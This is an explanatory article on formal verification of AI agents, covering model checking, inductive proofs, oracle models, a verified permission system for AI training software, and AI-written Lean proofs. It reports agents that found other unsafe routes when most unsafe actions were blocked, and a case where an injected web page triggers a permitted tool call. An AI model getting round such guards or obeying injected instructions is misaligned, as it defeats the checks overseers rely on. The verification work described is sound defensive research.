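# Model checking and theorem proving for formal models of AI systems

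## Formal models, quantified properties and oracles

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It works on a formal model, which describes the system by its possible states, the states it may start in and the steps it may take between states. A computer can then settle claims about every case the model allows, whereas ordinary testing samples only some of them. The two main techniques are model checking and theorem proving. In model checking, a program automatically checks a property against all behaviours of a model. In theorem proving, a person, a search algorithm or an AI system finds a mathematical derivation of the property, and a computer checks the derivation step by step. Chip designers use both techniques routinely, and researchers now also apply them to AI agents, systems in which a large language model (LLM) chooses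 actions such as running a program or paying a bill.

A verification problem has three inputs, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) labels S, E and Φ. S is a model of the system, and E is a model of its environment. Φ is the property, or specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. A verifier checks whether S, operating in E, satisfies Φ, and returns yes or no. With a "no" it typically also returns a counterexample, a specific case or run in which Φ fails, and some tools return a proof with a "yes".

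For AI systems, all three inputs can be hard to write. Nobody has a precise definition of "pedestrian" for verifying a car's vision software, and it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned part. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state and can be written without describing how the car recognises objects.

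### A spending agent

In a simple example, an agent may spend at most 3 units. A language model repeatedly requests a payment of d units, and a guard, a few lines of ordinary code, pays or refuses. The guard keeps a running total, spent, which starts at 0. If spent + d is at most 3, the guard pays and adds d to spent. Otherwise, it refuses and leaves spent unchanged.

The formal model uses an oracle in place of the process by which the language model arrives at d. An oracle is a part of the formal model that returns an answer, with no description of its inner workings. The set of answers it is allowed to return is the oracle domain, here {0, 1, 2, 3}. The guard and its total make up S, the oracle is E, and Φ can be any of several claims about S and E together.

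A state of the model is a value of spent, which on paper could be any whole number. The only starting state is 0. Writing spent′ for the total after a step, the permitted steps are

$$\text{spent}' = \begin{cases} \text{spent} + d & \text{if } \text{spent} + d \le 3 \\ \text{spent} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{for any } d \in \{0,1,2,3\}.$$

A state is reachable if the model can get to it from a starting state by permitted steps. If the oracle returns 2, then 2 again, then 1, the guard pays the first request, refuses the second and pays the third. The total goes 0, 2, 2, 3, so the states 2 and 3 are reachable. The model's set of states also includes 4, but no sequence of requests leads to it.

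"Total spending never exceeds 3" is an invariant, a condition that holds in every reachable state. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) gives the example of a buffer with room for b messages, which one process fills while another empties it. The invariant is 0 ≤ n ≤ b, where n is the number of messages in the buffer. Lamport's method is to attach conditions to points in each program, then check that they hold at the start and that any step taken while they hold leaves them true. A condition that passes both checks is an inductive invariant.

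A type is a label, such as "integer" or "text", that a programming language attaches to an expression, and a type checker rejects programs whose labels do not fit together. A type property is a guarantee that follows from passing this check, whatever values the program handles when it runs. An example is "every request that reaches the guard is a whole number". *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies type checking to agents that act by writing code. A programmer labels a call to the language model with the type it should return, such as Int for an integer. The language model then writes a small program, which runs only if the checker accepts it at that type. The host language, Haskell, also records side effects in types, so the checker rejects a program that deletes the server's files and then returns a correct integer. However, Int does not limit the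 size of the integer, so requests for 3 units and 3,000 units both pass the check.

The remaining claim, "Refusing an overspending request beats paying it", concerns scores. Suppose refusing a request scores 0 and paying one that overspends scores d − 10. The claim is then a utility comparison, which states that one option scores at least as high as another in every case of a domain (here, strictly higher). From a reachable state, only requests for 1, 2 or 3 can overspend, and paying them scores −9, −8 or −7, so refusing always scores higher. This follows by arithmetic from scores that somebody chose, and does not imply that any particular agent will refuse. The guard in the example refuses because of an if-statement, and would do so under any scoring.

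| Claim | Ranges over | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending never exceeds 3 | every reachable state | a reachable state with spent = 4 |
| Requests are whole numbers | every call to the guard | a call with the text "two" |
| Refusing beats overspending | every pair (spent, d) with spent + d > 3 | a pair with d − 10 ≥ 0 |

### What the oracle stands for

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes a similar problem with a larger budget. Two agents share 100,000 dollars. One may spend 45,000 and the other 60,000, and each sees only its own part of the state. Either payment alone is within budget, but if both go through at once, the agents overspend by 5,000. Sterling's remedy is a "meta-agent" that, like the guard above, sees the whole state and checks every proposed change against a list of invariants before committing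 it.

The theorem about this design quantifies over oracle traces. An oracle trace, which Sterling writes as ω, is a possibly infinite sequence containing every reply that the language models and tools give during a run, in order. Fixing ω makes the run deterministic, so "whatever the language model does" can be stated mathematically as "for every ω". The theorem is that for every ω, and every starting state that satisfies the invariants, every reachable state satisfies them too. Sterling estimates that about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs is LLM-generated, and reports catching errors in earlier versions. Checking proofs by reading them gives weaker assurance than checking them by computer, so the theorem is better taken as a pattern for stating a guarantee than as strong evidence about the software.

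People can also be oracles. In an extended version of Sterling's design, a human supervisor decides the cases that the meta-agent escalates, and may commit a change that breaks an invariant. The design checks the language model's replies but not the supervisor's decisions, so the guarantee holds only if every change the supervisor commits preserves the invariants.

The size of the oracle domain is a modelling choice. Language models return text, so *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a small formal language for composing LLM agents, treats a model call as a function from strings to strings. In an agent built that way, ordinary code has to turn the text into a number and handle replies such as "two or three, I think". A domain may well contain answers that the real component would never give. Seshia and colleagues call such an environment model "over-approximate". Claims about every case remain safe, since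 a spending cap that holds for all four possible requests also holds for a language model that only ever asks for 1. A claim that some case exists may be wrong about the real system, because the case may occur only in the model. The extra answers can also produce counterexamples that could never happen, and for a car in city traffic Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these that the verification would be useless in practice.

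The word "oracle" has two other established meanings. In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) traces the term to 1978. In computability theory, an oracle is a source of correct answers to problems that no machine can solve in general, an idea from Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938). The oracle in a model of an AI agent does not judge behaviour, and its outputs need not be correct.

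### Every case and some case

All three claims about the spending agent are quantified properties of the form "for every x in some domain", so a single counterexample is enough to refute any of them. Suppose a programmer writes the guard's test as d ≤ 3, forgetting to add what the agent has already spent. Every test with a single request passes. But of the 16 possible sequences of two requests, 6 overspend, and any one of these, such as 2 followed by 2, shows that the cap fails.

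Passing tests does not prove that a guard always prevents overspending. A tester could run all 1,048,576 sequences of ten requests, but a guard that wrongly reset its total to 0 after the tenth request would pass them all and could allow overspending on the eleventh. Lamport made a similar point about programs with several processes, which have too many possible orders of execution to test exhaustively.

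Checking cases one by one proves a claim if the list of cases is complete. Only six pairs of a reachable total and a request lead to overspending, so checking all six proves the utility comparison. Model checking extends this to runs of any length when the number of states is finite, because an endless run must keep returning to states it has already visited.

Conversely, a single witness proves a "there exists" claim. For example, one request for 3 proves that some sequence of requests spends the whole budget. Failing to find a witness disproves the claim only if the search covered the whole domain. Negating a claim of one form gives a claim of the other, so denying that every run respects the cap means asserting that some run breaks it.

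*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the general difference between existential and universal claims. Let R(a, w) be any relation that a program can decide in finitely many steps, where a is a problem and w is a candidate answer. An existential ($\Sigma_1$) claim has the form "some w satisfies R(a, w)", and can be established by finding one such w and running the check. A universal ($\Pi_1$) claim has the form "every w satisfies R(a, w)". When w ranges over all the natural numbers, checking finitely many cases cannot establish a universal claim, so a proof is needed. For example, "this program has an exploit" is existential, and "this program has no exploit" is universal.

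Theorem proving relies on the fact that "this statement has a proof" is also an existential claim. It replaces an endless list of cases with a single derivation, which a computer can check in finite time. The derivation's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, so an unreliable searcher does no harm as long as the checker is sound. The search can still fail, and no procedure can certify every true universal claim about arbitrary programs.

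Many useful properties mix the two forms. For example, "In every reachable state there is some request that the guard will pay" needs a witness for each state. In this model, a request for 0 works in all of them.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport also divided the properties of programs into safety and liveness properties. A safety property, such as the spending cap, states that something bad never happens. A liveness property, such as "the agent eventually spends its whole budget", states that something good eventually happens.

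*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the formal definitions of safety and liveness that are now standard. An execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a program that stops is treated as repeating its final state forever. A property P is a set of executions, and a program satisfies P if all its executions are in P. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite prefix with no continuation in P. For example, once the total reaches 4, the cap has failed, and a later refund does not undo it. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in P. For example, after a million requests for 0, the next could still be for 3.

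A log of a finite run can refute a safety property but not a liveness property. In practice, people care more about whether a program responds by a deadline than whether it responds eventually. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If a program must answer within two seconds, for example, a log can show that it failed to do so.

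Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the construction is short. Given P, let $\bar P$ contain every execution whose finite prefixes can all be continued into P; this is a safety property. Let L contain every execution that is in P or outside $\bar P$. If a finite sequence has no continuation in P, all its continuations fall outside $\bar P$, so every finite sequence can be continued into L, and L is a liveness property. The executions in both $\bar P$ and L are exactly those in P. For example, "spending reaches 3 and never goes above it" splits into the safety property "spending never goes above 3" and the liveness property "spending reaches at least 3".

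The safety half is easy to satisfy alone, because code that does nothing meets every safety specification and a guard that refuses every request never exceeds the budget. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, therefore measures enforcement by the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely. In one study it cites, of agents carrying out transactions, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left that share below 5% in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Nobody has yet replicated this result. The survey uses "safety property" more loosely than Alpern and Schneider do, to mean any temporal-logic formula that a plan should satisfy, including formulas about what must eventually happen.

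Safety proofs usually rest on an invariant. For liveness, *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the usual tool as a progress function, a number computed from the state that keeps dropping and guarantees the good outcome when it reaches 0. For the spending agent, the unspent budget, 3 − spent, is a natural candidate. It never rises, and while any money is left, it drops by 1 each time the oracle returns 1. If the oracle returns 1 infinitely often, the agent eventually spends everything. Without that assumption, the claim is false because the oracle may return 0 forever. The spending cap holds however often each answer occurs, as long as every answer lies in the oracle domain.

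## Checking every state of a finite model

The spending agent's total takes only four values, so a computer can check whether the agent can ever exceed the spending cap by visiting each state once and trying every request there. This is explicit-state search, the most direct form of model checking.

### Explicit-state search

The algorithm keeps a queue of states to examine and a set of states it has visited. For each visited state, it records the step that first led there.

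1. Put the starting states in the queue and the visited set, and test the property on each.
2. Take the first state off the queue and work out every state that a permitted step leads to.
3. Skip any that are already in the visited set. Test the property on each new one, record where it came from, and add it to the set and the queue.
4. If a state fails the test, follow the records back to a starting state and report that path as the counterexample.
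5. Otherwise repeat from step 2. If the queue runs empty, the property is an invariant.

For the spending agent, the queue starts with 0. The four possible requests lead from 0 to 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the search adds 1, 2 and 3 to the queue. From 1, the guard pays requests for 0, 1 or 2 and refuses 3, which leads to no new states. The search finds no new states from 2 or 3 either. The queue is now empty, and the search has checked 4 states and 16 transitions. The guard pays in 10 transitions and refuses in 6. No total goes above 3, so the cap holds.

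With the faulty guard, which tests only d ≤ 3, the search quickly finds a bad state. From a total of 1, a request for 3 now leads to 4, and tracing the recorded path back gives the counterexample "1, then 3". No counterexample is shorter, because the queue makes the search examine every state one step from the start before any state two steps away. The total can grow without limit under this guard, so the model has infinitely many reachable states, but the search stops at the first bad one. It would never stop on a model with infinitely many reachable states and no bad ones.

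A liveness property needs a different search, since no single state can violate it. In a finite model, a violation is a path to a loop on which the required event never happens. The spending agent has such a loop at 0, where the oracle can return 0 forever. To find such loops, a checker typically builds a small automaton that accepts runs that violate the property, then searches pairs of model and automaton states. These pairs form the product automaton, which can be much larger than the model when the property is complicated.

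### Too many states

Suppose ten agents each have a separate budget of 7 units. Each guard's total has 8 possible values, so there are 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 combinations. Storing them at 30 bits each takes about 4 gigabytes, and adding an eleventh agent raises this to about 35 gigabytes. This growth is known as state explosion. Checking a claim about one guard requires only that guard's 8 states, but checking a claim such as "no two agents are ever out of money at once" requires considering the combinations.

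Model checking is nevertheless popular. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, surveyed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found model checking in 130 of them and theorem proving in 18. Theorem proving has become more common in recent years, and they suggest state explosion as a possible reason.

Symbolic model checking handles whole sets of states at once by describing each set with a formula. It begins with the set of starting states, adds every state reachable in one more step, and repeats until the set stops growing. For the spending agent, the first set is "spent = 0" and the second is "0 ≤ spent ≤ 3". The third is the same as the second, so the search is finished. If the budget and the largest request were both a million, explicit search would try about a trillion transitions, while symbolic search would still need two rounds, with a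 formula hardly longer than before.

Many symbolic tools encode states as bits and store sets of them as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that merge the repeated parts of a truth table. A small diagram can describe a very large set, but the diagram's size depends heavily on the order in which it tests the bits. For some functions, including multiplication, the diagrams grow exponentially with the number of bits in any order.

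Bounded model checking looks only at runs of up to k steps. It turns the question "can the property fail within k steps?" into a single formula:

$$I(s_0) \land \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} T(s_i, s_{i+1}) \land \bigvee_{i=0}^{k} \lnot P(s_i)$$

Here I(s₀) means that s₀ is a starting state, T(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) means that a permitted step leads from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁, and P(sᵢ) means that the property holds in sᵢ. A program called a SAT solver then looks for states that make the formula true. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the property holds for the first k steps but may fail later. For example, the guard that resets its total after the tenth request passes a bounded check with k = 10.

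For an invariant, the bounded search is complete once every reachable state can be reached in at most k steps. For the spending agent, k = 1 is enough. If the oracle could return only 0 or 1, k would have to be 3. In larger models the smallest sufficient k is usually unknown and hard to compute, but a solver can find a sufficient value by looking for runs from the start that never repeat a state. If no such run has k + 1 steps, then k is enough. This test can give a larger k than necessary. For example, the spending agent has the run 0, 1, 2, 3, so the test gives k = 3 even though k = 1 is enough. Inductive proof, described in the next section, can cover longer runs without finding such a k.

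A search can also bound parameters, for example by stopping a clock at 3 to make the model finite. If the search then empties its queue of states left to explore, the result holds only for the model with the stopped clock.

### Secure Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump (2026) ran a search of this kind in *Secure Formal Raising*, on software meant to surround an AI system during training. Their earlier paper, *Formal Raising* (2026), proposed giving such a system machine-checkable ethical rules, ranked by priority. The newer paper covers security, specifically who may change the priorities and which tool calls and data exports are allowed.

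A state of the model consists of a clock, the policy's version number, two priorities (for privacy and for learning progress), a lifetime for permits, and at most one permit. Actors are teachers, students or outsiders. Four kinds of event can change the state:

- A teacher grants a named actor a permit for one tool call or one export.
- The permit is revoked.
- The clock advances.
- An actor attempts an operation, which the paper calls a commit.

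The operations are a harmless observation, a policy update, a tool call and a data export. Proposals to carry them out serve as the oracle, since the model leaves out how an AI system or an attacker chooses what to propose.

Each proposal comes with evidence about the actor's identity and the source of the request. Evidence is confirmed, refuted, unknown or inconsistent, and it is inconsistent if one report confirms it and another refutes it. A commit succeeds only if six conditions are all confirmed. They concern the actor's identity, the actor's role, the integrity of a policy update, the flow of confidential data, the permit, and whether the proposal refers to the current policy version. A condition that does not apply to an operation counts as confirmed.

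Drechsler and Plump state six invariants:

| Invariant | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Authorization | A tool call or export succeeds only if the actor holds a live permit for it |
| Single use | No permit is active after a successful tool call or export |
| Explicit flow | No successful tool call or export moves confidential data to a public destination |
| Policy integrity | Only a teacher with confirmed identity and source can change the policy; the version rises by 1 and the new values stay within limits |
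| Version binding | An active permit carries the current policy version |
| Conservative gate | No commit succeeds with an unknown or inconsistent condition, and rejected commits and grants change nothing |

Most of these restrict steps rather than states, so a search has to test them on every transition.

The first check varied the proposal and kept the state fixed, except for whether a matching permit was available. Combining four identity values, four source evidence values, three roles, four operations, two data labels, two destination labels and the presence or absence of a permit gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,536 cases. The C program admitted 440 of them: all 384 observations, 8 of 384 policy updates, 24 of 384 tool calls and 24 of 384 exports. Drechsler and Plump compared each result with a separately written test, though a mistake in the specification could affect both the program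 and the test.

In 18 of the 24 admitted tool calls, nothing confirms where the request came from. An admitted call needs confirmed identity (one value), a teacher or student (two roles), an allowed pair of labels (three) and a permit. That makes 6 combinations, and the program admits each of them with all four values of source evidence, only one of which confirms the source.

The second check ran the unchanged C code in a breadth-first search through sequences of events. It capped the clock at 3 and the policy version at 4, and used permit lifetimes of 1 or 2, priorities of 30 or 40, and three actor identifiers. A clock limit of 3 is just enough for a permit granted at time 0 with the initial lifetime of 2 to expire. The search visited 6,262 reachable states, checked 72,329,329 transitions, and found no invariant violations.

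The search also counted 21,708 successful tool calls and exports with unconfirmed source evidence. In Drechsler and Plump's example, a student holds a permit for a tool call, and an injected web page causes the student to propose one. The student's identity, role and permit are all valid, so the call goes through. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. None of the six invariants forbids it, so without this count the search would simply have reported success. The number depends on the search bounds and is not an estimate of how often attacks would work.

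The repair adds one line of code that requires confirmed source evidence for tool calls and exports too. A repeat search found no such cases, and the invariants still held. However, other software must now track which instruction led to each call.

Drechsler and Plump also proved the six invariants by hand. Most follow directly from the rules, because every commit rechecks all six conditions in the current state. Version binding needs a short induction. There is no permit at the start, a grant copies the current version into the permit, and a policy update cancels the permit as it raises the version. No other event changes the version. This argument holds for any clock value and any version number, including those far outside the search bounds. They also proved that admitting any evidence value besides "confirmed" would break policy integrity.

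However, the proof is about the mathematical rules, and the search tested the C code. The search also caught mistakes that the researchers planted in copies of the code. A copy that admitted inconsistent evidence violated policy integrity and the conservative gate, and one that kept a permit after a policy update violated version binding. Deleting one of the two deadline checks had no effect, because the clock event already cancels expired permits, but deleting both broke authorization. The search would miss a bug that first appears at policy version 5, and Drechsler and Plump do not present the search as a proof that the C code is correct.

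Both the proof and the intended use of the code assume that the software labels identities, sources and data correctly, that an attacker cannot alter the checking code or the state directly, and that nothing intervenes between the final check and its effect. If confidential data is labeled "public", for example, the flow condition lets it through. The tests did not include a real language model, identity service or network tool.

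### Checking an agent's own program

Java PathFinder, a modified Java virtual machine, applies the same idea to Java programs. It runs a program down one path, backs up, and tries the alternatives. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that the tool also matches new states against old ones, so it has fewer to explore. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) adapts the tool to rational agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. Programmers write these agents' decision rules by hand, so a checker can read an agent's beliefs directly and test claims such as "the car accelerates only if it believes that it is safe".

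Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, used AJPF to check agents that steer satellites into formation. Their model kept the agent's code but left out the physics and the control software. Whenever the agent acted, the model could change the information the agent received, such as "close to the middle position" or "thruster x is broken", and AJPF tried every combination from the chosen list. The table gives some of their results on a dual-core laptop. It counts the states of the product automaton, and the property checked differs from row to row.

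| What the model included | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, thruster x may fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite, thrusters x, y and z may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A leader arranging four satellites in a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| A leader moving four satellites from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

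The largest check processed only about 3.5 states per second. AJPF is slow partly because it runs the agent's real code in an interpreter, which itself runs on the modified virtual machine. For the property in the second row, Dennis and colleagues had to leave out failures of the other two thrusters because the automaton would have taken too long to build. Other work with the tool has also been small in scale. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) points out that the largest case in an earlier comparison of AJPF with the model checkers SPIN and PRISM had 408 states.

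The checks still led the researchers to add plans for cases that simulation and testing had missed, in which information changed quickly. For example, a report of a broken thruster could arrive after the agent had already aborted its manoeuvre.

Dennis and colleagues wrote their assumptions about the world into the properties they checked. The 33-state check, for instance, showed that the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position, provided that it receives a plan whenever it requests one and that carrying out the plan leads it to believe it has arrived. Whether the satellite is actually there depends on its sensors, whose accuracy needs separate evidence. In another example, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a trapped person. The proof that it finds the person assumes that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still, and it fails without that last assumption.

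### Choosing the most ethical plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to an agent that ranks its plans by an ethical policy in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). They verified that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes this property as the agent selecting a plan that violates a principle only if all its other options are worse.

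*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a test case in which an uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing. The policy treats harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The four possible plans are to land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with power lines, or in a field containing people. The road and the power lines put property at risk. Each plan may or may not be available, which gives 16 combinations. The model checker confirmed that the aircraft uses the road only when it cannot use the empty field. The condition it checked compares only the available plans, so landing in the field with people satisfies it if there is no other plan.

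An agent can follow its policy correctly and still make a bad decision. Dennis and Fisher built a smart-home agent that was supposed to evacuate the house in a fire. At night it had to turn on the lights so people could see their way out, but the designers had given lighting a small negative score for using electricity. The agent followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one, so it ruled out the evacuation.

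Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, checked an ethical component on its own and inside a simulated world. The component predicts the outcome of each action a robot could take. It discards the actions that are worse for humans, then discards any remaining actions that are worse for the robot. For the check in isolation, they gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a human falls into a hole, the robot falls into a hole, a human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. AJPF verified that the component selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same.

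The simulated world was a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle, a robot, and two humans who each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its goal, but could not verify that no human falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. Dennis and colleagues then proved the weaker claim that each human does not fall in if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. A probabilistic model checker calculated that the first human never falls in and the second falls in about 72% of the time.

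In earlier experiments with small physical robots and a different implementation of the component, the robot saved at least one of two "humans" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot could cross the whole world in a single step.

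## Proofs that cover unboundedly many cases

Checking every state of the spending agent with a budget of 3 does not settle what happens with a budget of 4, or of a million. A proof by induction can cover every budget, and runs of every length, in a few lines. It has three parts:

1. The invariant holds in every starting state.
2. Whenever the invariant holds before a permitted step, it also holds after that step.
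3. No state that satisfies the invariant violates the property.

Parts 1 and 2 make the invariant inductive. It holds after 0 steps, so it holds after 1, and so on for any number of steps. Part 3 then rules out a violation in every reachable state.

### The spending cap for every budget

Let the budget B be any non-negative integer, and let the oracle return any non-negative integer d. The guard pays if spent + d ≤ B and refuses otherwise. The invariant is 0 ≤ spent ≤ B.

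- At the start, spent = 0, and 0 ≤ 0 ≤ B.
- If the guard pays, the new total is spent + d. This is at most B, because the guard has just tested that, and at least 0, because neither spent nor d is negative.
- If the guard refuses, the total stays the same.
- A violation would need spent > B, which the invariant excludes.

In the proof, only the lower bound uses the assumption that requests are non-negative. If the oracle could return −5, the recorded total would still never exceed B, but it could fall to −5, and the agent could then pay out B + 5.

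The proof is about whole numbers of any size, but most code uses integers with a fixed number of bits. In many languages, adding 1 to the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, gives −2,147,483,648. If the agent has spent 1 and requests 2,147,483,647, the sum wraps around to a negative number, which is below the budget, so the guard allows the payment. Writing the test as d ≤ B − spent avoids this, because the invariant keeps B − spent between 0 and B.

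### A true invariant that is not inductive

Suppose the guard instead tracks how much money is left. The model now has two variables: spent, which starts at 0, and left, which starts at B. The guard pays if d ≤ left, adding d to spent and subtracting it from left.

"Spent never exceeds B" is still true but no longer inductive. The state with spent = B and left = 1 satisfies it, and a request for 1 then leads to spent = B + 1. The model never reaches that state, but part 2 of the proof must cover every state that satisfies the invariant.

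The remedy is to strengthen the invariant until it excludes such states. Here, "spent + left = B, and left ≥ 0" works. At the start, spent is 0 and left is B, so they sum to B. After a payment, (spent + d) + (left − d) is still B, and left − d is at least 0 because the guard tested d ≤ left. A refusal changes neither variable. Since left is never negative, spent = B − left is at most B.

A step that breaks the invariant is sometimes a real bug. One example is the guard with the faulty reset, which here sets left back to B after the tenth request. If the agent has spent anything by then, the reset breaks spent + left = B, and this time the model can reach the state before the reset. A proof has to cover the reset however late it comes. When a proof attempt fails at a step, someone still has to work out whether the model can reach the state before that step.

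Every true invariant has an inductive strengthening, because the set of reachable states is itself inductive. Explicit-state search lists the states in that set. For an infinite model, the proof needs a formula that describes the set, or a larger inductive set that is still safe, and no general method always finds one. The standard proofs that a well-typed program stays well typed as it runs also use induction over steps.

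### Finding proofs and checking them

Finding a strengthening can take insight, but checking one is routine. Verification tools therefore separate the search for a proof from the check.

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, the programmer annotates code with conditions that must hold before and after each function and with an invariant for each loop. The tool turns these into proof obligations, formulas that must all be true for the program to meet its specification. It passes them to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula about numbers and other data. For the guard's payment step, the tool asks the solver for values that satisfy

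$$\text{spent} \le B \;\land\; \text{spent} + d \le B \;\land\; \text{spent}' = \text{spent} + d \;\land\; \text{spent}' > B.$$

No values do, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the obligation passes. With the faulty guard that tests only d ≤ B, the solver could return the counterexample B = 3, spent = 1 and d = 3.

In interactive theorem provers such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, a user writes the proof as a series of commands. This is the step case of the spending proof in Lean:

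```lean
def step (B spent d : Nat) : Nat :=
  if spent + d ≤ B then spent + d else spent

theorem step_keeps_cap (B spent d : Nat) (h : spent ≤ B) :
    step B spent d ≤ B := by
  unfold step
  split <;> omega
```

`Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 up, and `h` is the assumption that the cap holds before the step. The command `unfold` replaces `step` with its definition, `split` separates the payment and refusal cases, and `omega` searches for an arithmetic proof of each. Lean then passes the complete derivation to its kernel, a small program that checks every inference. The kernel should reject a bad derivation whether it comes from a bug in `omega`, a person, or a language model.

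According to Li and Wang (2026) in *AutoSpec*, solver-based tools automate more of the work but limit what a specification can express, while interactive provers allow much richer specifications but have traditionally required a lot of expertise and manual effort to write proofs.

### AI proof search

Language models have cut that effort sharply. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is about infinitely many zeros of a function, so checking them one at a time could never prove it.

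The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, without anyone having to read its 17 million lines. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four criteria: the statement, which experts had vetted, is the one in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library; the code compiles; two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement; and Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. One of these checkers took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took just over 3 minutes on 64, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean's developers recommend using several kernels because any of them can have bugs, as Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

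Proofs about software tend to differ from proofs in mathematics. Li and Wang compared AI-written proofs about Rust programs with a research-level Lean development on the Navier–Stokes equations. Splitting a goal into cases made up 27.6% of the steps in the software proofs, against 11.8% in the mathematics, because programs branch and loop. The largest tenth of the theorems accounted for almost half of all steps, and judging by their names, most of those theorems were about loops, recursion and invariants.

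Four groups measured how often AI systems can write proofs about software in Lean:

- Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, used problems from programming contests, with Rust solutions and specifications from an existing benchmark.
- Li and Wang translated 159 Rust programs into Lean and wrote a specification for each.
- Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a prover that can divide a task among hundreds of copies of a model. They tested it on existing benchmarks and on harder statements that an AI agent had generated.
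- Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, used whole software repositories. The AI had to write the code as well as prove that it met every specification.

| Task set | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,325 theorems about 1,007 contest problems (Serbanuta and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | All proved |
| 159 Rust programs (Li and Wang) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.0% proved |
| The same 159 programs | GPT-6 Sol, the next best | 18.9% proved |
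| 600 proof obligations from industrial software (Ganguly and colleagues) | EasyProver, using Claude Fable 5 | 597 proved or refuted |
| 2,000 generated statements about Rust programs (Ganguly and colleagues) | EasyProver, 30 minutes each | 1,054 proved |
| 43 repositories with 2,705 specifications (Ye and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 at high effort | 27 fully solved |

The success rates depend heavily on the set-up. Opus 5.5 proved everything in Serbanuta and colleagues' study, which gave it up to three hours and 40 official checks per theorem, with unlimited trial runs in between. It proved 73% in Li and Wang's study, which allowed 100 tool calls per program. On their harder programs, which had specifications based on named theorems from the literature, it proved only half. Li and Wang's proofs also treat floating-point numbers as exact, so they don't cover rounding errors in the real programs.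 Some of the 2,000 statements in Ganguly and colleagues' generated set are deliberately false, so even a perfect prover would probably not prove them all.

The contest proofs took a median of 3.4 minutes and cost a median of $1.20. One of the programs reverses the digits of an integer, keeping the digits still to be processed in `cur` and the reversed digits so far in `res`. For 123, (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32), then (0, 321). Opus 5.5 used the invariant that neither number is negative and that moving the remaining digits of `cur` onto `res` gives the right answer. When `cur` reaches 0, no digits remain, so `res` is the answer. The model wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines, in about two minutes.

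Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for a company that verifies code for customers with this tool, contrast their result with the 13.95% that GPT-5.5 scored on the same benchmark using Verus. But GPT-5.5 had only one attempt at each problem. When they gave Opus 5.5 up to ten attempts in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it proved 49. Much of the gap therefore comes from newer models and repeated feedback. The published Verus proofs may also have helped, since the model could have seen them in training. *RAIN* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% in Rocq on a repository published after the language model's release, which is some evidence against memorisation as a general explanation.

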